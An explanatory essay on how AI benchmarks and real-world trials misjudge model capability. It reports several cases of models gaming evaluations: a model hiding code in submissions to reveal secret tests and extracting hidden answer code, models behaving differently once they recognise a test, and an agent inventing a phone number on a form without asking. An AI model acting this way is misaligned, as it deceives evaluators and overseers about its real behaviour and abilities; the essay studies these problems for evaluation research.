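To change its behaviour in this way, a model has to distinguish a test from ordinary use, which many models can do at least partly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

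However, a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research from the same year in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

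The best recent evidence that representative task design can matter for AI systems comes from a comparison of test results with real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57 to 84% of test attempts, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 24% in real use.

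The models' success seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they recognised the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In those attempts, they had probably mistaken a genuine warning for an attacker's trick.

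The study included only six models, and the researchers acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Some test cases may also have been more difficult than the real ones and easier to misread. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the test would have thought the models less careful than they were in practice. The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

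An evaluator can measure part of this effect by changing what a model knows about the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did so with two Anthropic models in a task that tempted them to take a shortcut. Telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour had these effects:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the message | Took the shortcut with the message |
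|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from one artificial task, and Fable 5.2 still exploited a flaw in a more ordinary programming task. But if the difference holds up, a finding of almost no effect in one model could be badly wrong for the next.

Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise, for example by building them from real transcripts. Even then, according to Infobae, a model may detect the test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, and newer models may recognise a test as artificial when older ones did not. Test designers therefore have to recheck their tests against real use whenever a new model appears.

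### Which real tasks the test should represent

Brunswik had trouble defining a population of situations even for one student judging sizes. Evaluators have a harder job with a general-purpose model, because one person uses it to write a wedding speech and another uses it to repair a database.

The population also changes in response to the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that people give an old model mostly easy tasks and then trust its successor with more hard ones:

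| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 30% | 10% | 84% |
| New model | 95% | 60% | 50% | 77.5% |

The new model is better at both kinds of task, but it succeeds less often in use. An evaluator who sampled tasks from the old model's logs would predict a 91.5% success rate for the new one, which is higher than its users will experience.

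The wording of questions is another source of variation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark design as sampling a question and then a way of phrasing it. Benchmark designers choose the questions but usually write each in only one way, and nobody knows how often real users would phrase it differently. Models can be sensitive to such differences. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in the benchmark's wording, but 70%, 60% and 40% of the time in three other equally common wordings, its true success rate on that question is 65%. Repeating the benchmark's wording would only estimate the 90% more precisely.

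The best reply is to define a narrower population, as in the research that used pairs of German cities. For example, OpenAI can draw a random sample of the requests that programmers made to Codex in September, keeping the original wording. The result applies only to that month and those users, but the evaluator can repeat the test to see how fast the result changes. The sample also excludes tasks that people don't yet trust the model to do, so anyone who wants to know about those has to choose them another way.

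Bloom chose conjectures for their interest and difficulty, much as Ericsson chose situations that distinguish experts. Bloom acknowledges that the choice was personal, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics. Many of the other Erdős problems are also much easier, so Astra's 3% does not estimate the share of open problems in mathematics that Astra could solve.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

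Finding out whether an AI system is better than a person requires testing both. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make this comparison with the same care as psychologists who study infants. Babies stare longer when researchers show them an object floating without support, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

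Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer, with examples from image recognition:

- **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to a photograph can make a program call a cat a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made the program view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool it also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
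- **Limit humans like machines.** Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But the program has to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels tended to agree with the program more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, then suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but the patches had been chosen for people. With patches chosen for programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

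Fairer tests can also confirm a difference between people and AI systems. Nine programs learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task easy, and none of the three adjustments seems likely to close the gap. The programs are old, but the reasoning still applies.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar problem in research on language. People did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

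A fair test for a model can differ from a fair test for people. In ARC-AGI-3, human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their situation than the Standard harness. A researcher could test people under a similar limit to the model's by having a different person make each move, with only the notes that earlier players chose to leave. If their scores fell as sharply as Astra's, the Standard harness would be testing note-taking as well as the ability to learn a game.

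The human baseline needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against measuring machines by an inflated idea of human competence. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all its games, but this doesn't mean a typical person solves them all. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level, which leaves out those who failed. OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

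As with people, blaming the test can become an excuse for every failure. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, which discusses Firestone's argument, concludes that it remains unclear how many of the differences between human and machine vision come from unfair comparisons. Researchers can settle particular cases by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, as the airline would with a stiff pedal. The right test also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone studying how vision works may want to give a program input like that of a human eye, but a hospital choosing between a program and a radiologist should test each with the equipment it would use in practice.

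### Stating a theory of capability before testing

Many of these disputes arise because evaluators never said what the score was supposed to measure. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should first state a theory of capability, an account of how the capability produces right and wrong answers.

Most benchmarks assume, without saying so, that a score is the true level of ability plus random error:

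*score* = *ability* + *error*

If this is right, an evaluator can just average over many questions, because the errors cancel out. Jo and Wilson object that AI errors are often systematic. Wording, settings and context can each shift the result in a consistent direction, so their version adds a term for each:

*score* = *ability* + *effect of wording* + *effect of settings* + *effect of context* + *error*

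Adding questions to a test reduces only random error. Even if ARC-AGI-3 had included ten times as many games, the Standard harness would still have lowered Astra's score.

Other theories treat a capability as several skills. In one that Jo and Wilson describe, a correct answer may require every skill the question involves, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. This theory suits the Erdős benchmark, where a model has to find an argument and then write it in Lean. If a model could find an argument for 20% of the conjectures, and finish the Lean version of a quarter of those within the budget, it would score 5%. An evaluator who assumed that the score measured only mathematical ability would underestimate that ability by a factor of four. Someone who had listed both skills would know to test them separately.

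Jo and Wilson offer an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers record and justify their assumptions, without claiming that any one theory is best. The card is of little use unless researchers fill it in before they see the results. Otherwise a developer can decide that the benchmark tested intelligence if the score is high, or memory if it is low.

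## Why realistic AI benchmarks can still overstate capability

Many benchmark designers now take their tasks from real work, but turning that work into a test item changes it. Suppose a user complains that a calendar app "shows the wrong day". A programmer on the project asks which time zone the user is in, learns that a colleague chose the current behaviour on purpose, agrees on a solution with him, writes it, and revises it when someone else objects. A test item has to be repeatable, so the benchmark designer replaces the vague complaint with a precise request, supplies the right version of the code, leaves out the user and the colleagues, and writes a program to check the result.

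The designer makes each change for a good reason, since she couldn't otherwise compare many models cheaply and fairly. But the programmer had to be good at working out what the user meant and at getting colleagues to agree, and the model doesn't. The model may score well partly because the designer has already done some of the job. Leaving people out can also make a task harder, because the model has nobody to ask. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a benchmark overstates or understates capability.

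### Passing the tests and getting accepted

Evaluators have checked this most closely for software. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a real problem in an open-source project and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Programmers on the 12 projects it draws from have already fixed all 500 problems. A program then runs the projects' own tests, which the model can't see, and the patch must pass them all.

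In practice, a patch has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who look after the project and decide which changes to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's patches passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and found none that a project could accept without more work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests:

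| Problem with the patch | 4 patches that passed | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor-quality code | 50% | 64% |

The automatic tests were fairly good at detecting whether the code worked. They didn't check documentation or readability, and problems with these were nearly as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. METR roughly estimated that someone would need 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, while the tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model had done useful work, but passing the tests overstated how much.

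Four patches are too few to estimate how often passing patches are unacceptable. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to accept, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects.

METR (2026) dealt with both problems in a later study. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

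This shows how much maintainers' judgements vary, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. On average, acceptance rates were about 35 percentage points below benchmark scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. METR concludes that, even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

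The study measured first attempts, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR says it isn't claiming that the models can't write acceptable patches, since better instructions or feedback might fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Still, the results show that a 60% score doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's problems without help.

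### Tests that are too strict or too lax

Automatic tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

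In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults together, and the tests check for all three even though the problem description mentions only one.

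OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is too high as an estimate of the error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. If a model couldn't solve any of the 82, its highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

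Some models could get around the flaws because they had seen the problems in training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of problems or their original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it used memorised release notes from the project to help guess a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. A flawed test can therefore score a model that reasons well below one that has memorised the answer.

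In METR's review of failed patches for 27 problems, maintainers found only one problem where the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because the true rate could be as high as about 19% given such a small sample, and because a model can write a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also bad.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation because about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete patch could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests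 were lax or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required.

OpenAI attributes many of the flaws to how the tasks were originally written. People wrote the descriptions for colleagues, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular solution. Once a benchmark designer removes the discussion, the description alone may not explain what the tests require.

### When a model cheats

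A model can also pass a task without doing it as intended. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

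The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those four tasks.

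Someone who wants finished software would count cheating as a failure, because code that passes a test without doing the job is useless to them. But cheating doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated raises the estimate if it mostly cheats on tasks it can't do. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

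Benchmarks have hidden tests that ordinary work lacks, just as the simulator had a fan that warned a pilot of gusts. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Evaluators can also reword the instructions, which METR believes affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

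### Contractors and maintainers

A time horizon also depends on whose time the evaluators measure. A contractor new to a project has to find the relevant code, learn the project's conventions and work out why earlier programmers made the choices they did. A maintainer already knows most of this. In a small comparison METR published in 2025, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve the same problems in METR's own code.

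If those ratios apply elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between about 7 and 24 minutes. A model that could do half of such tasks would have a two-hour horizon compared with contractors, but a much shorter one compared with maintainers, whose work it might take over. Contractors are also a weak guide to quality, because they may not know what maintainers expect and could pass the tests with patches that maintainers would reject.

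Contractors who are new to a project are still the right comparison for some purposes. A company that would otherwise hire a contractor wants to know whether a model would do better. A model that starts without knowing the project is also in a similar position to a newcomer, so comparing the two is a fairer test of how well each solves an unfamiliar problem. But the comparison doesn't show whether a project's own maintainers would save time by using the model.

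In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. At the time, leading models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. But those models were far weaker than current ones, and developers have had more practice with AI since then.

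### Tests of knowledge and people using AI

Developers using AI perform differently from AI working alone, and the difference can be even larger for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, one group could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Leading models had outscored experts on some biology benchmarks, and the researchers chose the models for their benchmark results.

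Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main series of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it.

With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence of how much AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The low success rate with AI is more informative, because about 95% of the people who had the models still didn't finish.

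Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Some practical skills are also easier to demonstrate than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A much larger trial found a similar gap for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Some people used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models:

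| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using AI did no better than the control group on either measure. According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, tests with simulated patients also failed to predict how badly people would do. These tests can easily miss the problem if the simulated patient mentions every important symptom in the first message.

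Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and Bean and colleagues tested even older ones (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), so the results of both trials are a poor guide to what people could achieve with current models. But even with current models, a person's result with AI wouldn't measure the model's capability alone, because it also depends on the person.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts. A patient gives it those facts 60% of the time, and when the model is right, she believes and remembers its answer 60% of the time. If she never gets the answer any other way, she will be right in about 34% of cases (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6). Raising the model's accuracy with complete facts to 100% would increase this only to 36%. Better questions from the model could help her much more, even if its medical knowledge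 stayed the same.

A health service that wants to offer a chatbot to the public needs to test it with members of the public, whereas a company that wants a model to read medical records without human help needs to test the model alone.

### How benchmark tasks compare with actual work

Even if every task were realistic, a benchmark could still contain the wrong mix of tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with 1,016 American occupations. They found that the tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields where people do much of their work on computers had very few tasks:

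| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues used AI models to classify the tasks. On a sample of 90, human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time. Errors of that size could move some tasks between fields, but can hardly explain why so few tasks are in management.

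Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour work that is easy to describe and check automatically. This probably makes benchmarks overstate how well models do across all work, because developers also use automatically checked tasks to train models. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of programming tasks and 40% of everything else. On a benchmark with 80% programming tasks, it would score 72%. Computing and mathematics jobs make up 7.6% of employment, and if programming tasks made up the same share of the benchmark, the model would score 43%.

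But weighting tasks by employment isn't always appropriate. Someone choosing a programming assistant has no reason to care how well it drafts contracts. A score based mostly on programming tasks is fine if nobody presents it as a score for work in general.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Some benchmarks are designed to cover a wider range of work. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce things such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI says that professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers judge the work as a whole, which avoids some of the problems of automatic tests. Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks, and none covered more kinds of work than GDPval. GDPval's 220 public tasks covered 48% of the fields of work and 59% of the skills in their study.

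The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. A model gets the client's brief and files, and reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. Many of the projects involve design, video, audio or three-dimensional models. Wang and colleagues could classify only nine of the projects, which covered 22% of fields and 17% of skills, so these percentages are weak evidence of how varied the whole index is.

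GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5 equalled or beat a professional in about 39% of GDPval comparisons, but did acceptable work on fewer than 2% of the Remote Labor Index projects. These scores are about a year old and don't describe current models. The comparison is still useful because both scores come from the same model at about the same time, so most of the difference must have come from the tests and how people ran them.

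Remote Labor Index projects usually take longer than GDPval tasks and require a wider range of software and file types. A GDPval reviewer compares two pieces of work, while a Remote Labor Index reviewer judges whether a client would accept the model's work. An average client might reject both of the pieces a GDPval reviewer compares. A company that uses models mainly for reports would learn more from GDPval, while an animation studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

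Both benchmarks are more realistic than an exam, but they still supply a written brief and the relevant files. The model can't ask the client what "make it more modern" means, or show an early draft and find out that the client wanted something else. Freelancers and employees do this all the time. Either benchmark could rank two models wrongly if one is much better at working out what the client wants.

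### Predicting new tasks from a profile of abilities

No benchmark can include every task a company might give a model. Some researchers therefore want to measure a model's component abilities and use them to predict how it will do on new tasks. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain this approach by analogy with the high jump. If an athlete clears 85% of her attempts, we still can't tell whether she can clear two metres, because the bar may have been low. We can predict how she will do at any height if we know the greatest height she can reliably clear.

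Researchers can use a method called ADeLe to build a model's profile from existing benchmarks. They first write a scale for each ability, such as working memory or understanding what other people think. Level 0 means a question doesn't require the ability, and level 5 means it requires more of it than most people have. An AI model then rates every benchmark question on these scales. The researchers compare the ratings with the questions that the model being tested gets right, and estimate the level at which it begins to fail.

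Prunty and colleagues measured 18 abilities in six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their work. They combined the two to score how well a system suits a task. They argue that employees are good judges of what their own work requires, even if they can't predict what an unfamiliar AI system will do. Job requirements also change more slowly than AI models, so a company could keep its list of requirements and update only its measurements of the AI systems.

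An accurate profile of where each system fails could make a weaker system more useful than a stronger one. Suppose system A succeeds at 85% of tasks, and all its failures are among the 20% that need careful reading of diagrams. A company can give those tasks to people and trust A with the rest. System B succeeds at 95% of tasks, but nobody can predict which ones it will fail. The company has to check all of B's work or accept that one result in twenty will be wrong.

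There is some evidence that profiles can predict results on benchmark questions. The 2025 ADeLe paper reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would answer particular questions correctly. That is better than guessing, but how much better depends on how often the models were right. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.

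Predicting workplace results is harder. Prunty and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems whose abilities they already knew, and it recovered those abilities. This is a sensible check of the calculations, but it can't show that real models follow the theory, because the simulated systems were designed to follow it. The researchers present their scores as a way to choose which uses to try first, and say that companies still need to run pilots.

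The scores may overstate capability partly because employees rated how important each ability was to a task, not what level of it the task requires. Suppose a task needs level 3 in both memory and planning, and employees rate the two as equally important. A system with level 5 in memory and level 1 in planning would have the same average as a system with level 3 in both, but it couldn't do the task. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets the required level.

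A profile also relies on an ability staying much the same when conditions change. A written test would have given the children who sold vegetables in Kolkata a low arithmetic rating, which would have understated their ability at the market. Astra's scores on identical games changed greatly with the harness, so it might need a separate profile for each harness. And if the benchmarks behind a profile never require a model to ask a client a question, the profile can't show how well the model asks them.

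Using a model's profile to predict its performance is most attractive where representative tasks are impossible, for example because a company hasn't yet decided what a new job will involve. Researchers could test this approach fairly by profiling a model, publishing predictions for a set of workplace tasks, and only then having the model do them. They would need to compare the predictions with a simpler forecast, such as the model's success rate on the most similar tasks it has already done. If the profile-based predictions were no more accurate, a company would do better to spend its money on a pilot.

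## Testing AI systems on single tasks in the real world

A company's pilot mostly helps that company decide whether to use a model. Researchers have started to run and publish similar trials to find out more generally what AI systems can do. They give an AI agent, a model that works through many steps using tools such as a web browser, one long task in the real world, and then study closely what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this open-world evaluation. They list five dimensions on which it differs from an ordinary benchmark:

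| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | An isolated test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to remove obstacles unrelated to the capability |
| Method of evaluation | An average score | Close study of the agent's logs |

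A test doesn't have to fit the last column in every row. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in an isolated environment, but they had a single long task and people judged the result in detail.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate capability, partly because developers can train models on automatically scored tasks, but that they can also understate it. An agent that could do the task may get stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and an evaluator with hundreds of tasks can't step in each time. She also can't spend much on each task. The compiler cost about $20,000. Even at $1,000 per task, running a 300-task benchmark once would cost $300,000.

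Benchmarks are designed to measure average performance, whereas Kapoor and colleagues mostly want to know the best an agent can do with plenty of money and some help. They think this gives early warning of abilities that may soon be cheap and common.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues run a project called CRUX to carry out such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so the researchers were more interested in the administrative steps. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review by Apple's staff.

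The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a widely used harness. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. They also did two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple's review system.

In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own requirement to approve the release, or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable and came when the agent couldn't find the login details the researchers had given it. After a team member prompted it to look again, it found a stored key that let it carry on without logging in.

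When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent also made one up, using a number of the kind reserved for fiction, instead of asking the researchers. They discovered this only later, in the logs. They think they may have encouraged it by telling the agent that they would judge it on how often it needed unnecessary help.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent was set to check every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision, and these checks accounted for nearly all the rest. Partway through and unprompted, the agent handed the checks to subagents (extra copies of the model that do part of the work) and began keeping shorter notes. The cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

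The finished app works, but it has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so approval is weak evidence of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

### Working on unpublished research questions

An agent can publish an app largely by following a known procedure, but research often has no such procedure. A later CRUX experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents could do research. It used the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that classifies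 data in tables receives data unlike its training data.

The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8, again with OpenClaw, then had six days to answer each one and write a paper. It had web access, extra computing power for experiments, and a $3,000 budget for model usage. For each question, one of the original authors reviewed the model's paper as if for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on the persona question got a 2 ("reject") and the other got a 1 ("strong reject").

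The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in OpenClaw that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey taken before the results came in, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with their results. Their early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial data sets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent could get feedback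 from an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

To check whether a different harness would produce better research, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and failed to produce anything new.

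There are other reasons for caution about the result. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as the researchers point out. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had failed. They fell short of good published research, but the original authors had spent months on theirs. Nobody asked a human researcher to answer the same questions in six days, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have done better than the agents in the same time.

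*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, found something similar when it tested seven models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. The models could devise and build practical solutions, but their best solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques. Newer models have also fallen short in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

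### What one success shows

An evaluator has to say what a success would show. The Claude agents' compiler could compile Linux and passed 99% of a standard set of tests. But it produced less efficient code than an established compiler with its optimisations switched off, and users complained that it failed on "hello world", one of the simplest programs. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed about the experiment because its author hadn't made clear whether he was testing how long agents can work productively or whether they can write software that people would want to use. The experiment was strong evidence on the first question and weak evidence on the second.

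The App Store experiment had a clearer target. An agent can't get an app published by luck alone, so one success is excellent evidence that this agent could publish one in those conditions, with that amount of help. It is much weaker evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time it tries. The chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* independent tries is known as pass@k:

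pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 10%, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so pass@10 is about 65%. An agent that fails nine times out of ten will therefore probably succeed at least once in ten tries. The same is true if ten teams each run the experiment once, and readers may hear only from the teams that succeeded.

Even if nobody has hidden any failures, one success in one run excludes very little. The chance of succeeding in a single run is just *p*. At the usual one-sided 95% level, we reject any value of *p* that would have made a result this good less than 5% likely. So we can reject only success rates below 5%, and an agent that fails 19 times out of 20 is still compatible with the result. More successes would raise this limit, at a cost:

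| Runs, all successful | Success rates excluded | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | $1,000 |
| 3 | Below 37% | $3,000 |
| 10 | Below 74% | $10,000 |
| 30 | Below 90% | $30,000 |

By the same arithmetic, if we treat the two main research runs as attempts at the same kind of task, their two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The stronger evidence against the agents is that they made the same mistakes in every run.

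How much reliability matters depends on who is using the agent. A 10% success rate would be too low for a business that pays an agent to publish its only app, but good enough for a spammer who wants to flood the App Store. At $25 per submission, the spammer would spend $250 per published app, plus the cost of checking on the submissions. Kapoor and colleagues were worried about spam, so it was reasonable for them to warn Apple after one success, which they did four weeks before publishing their results.

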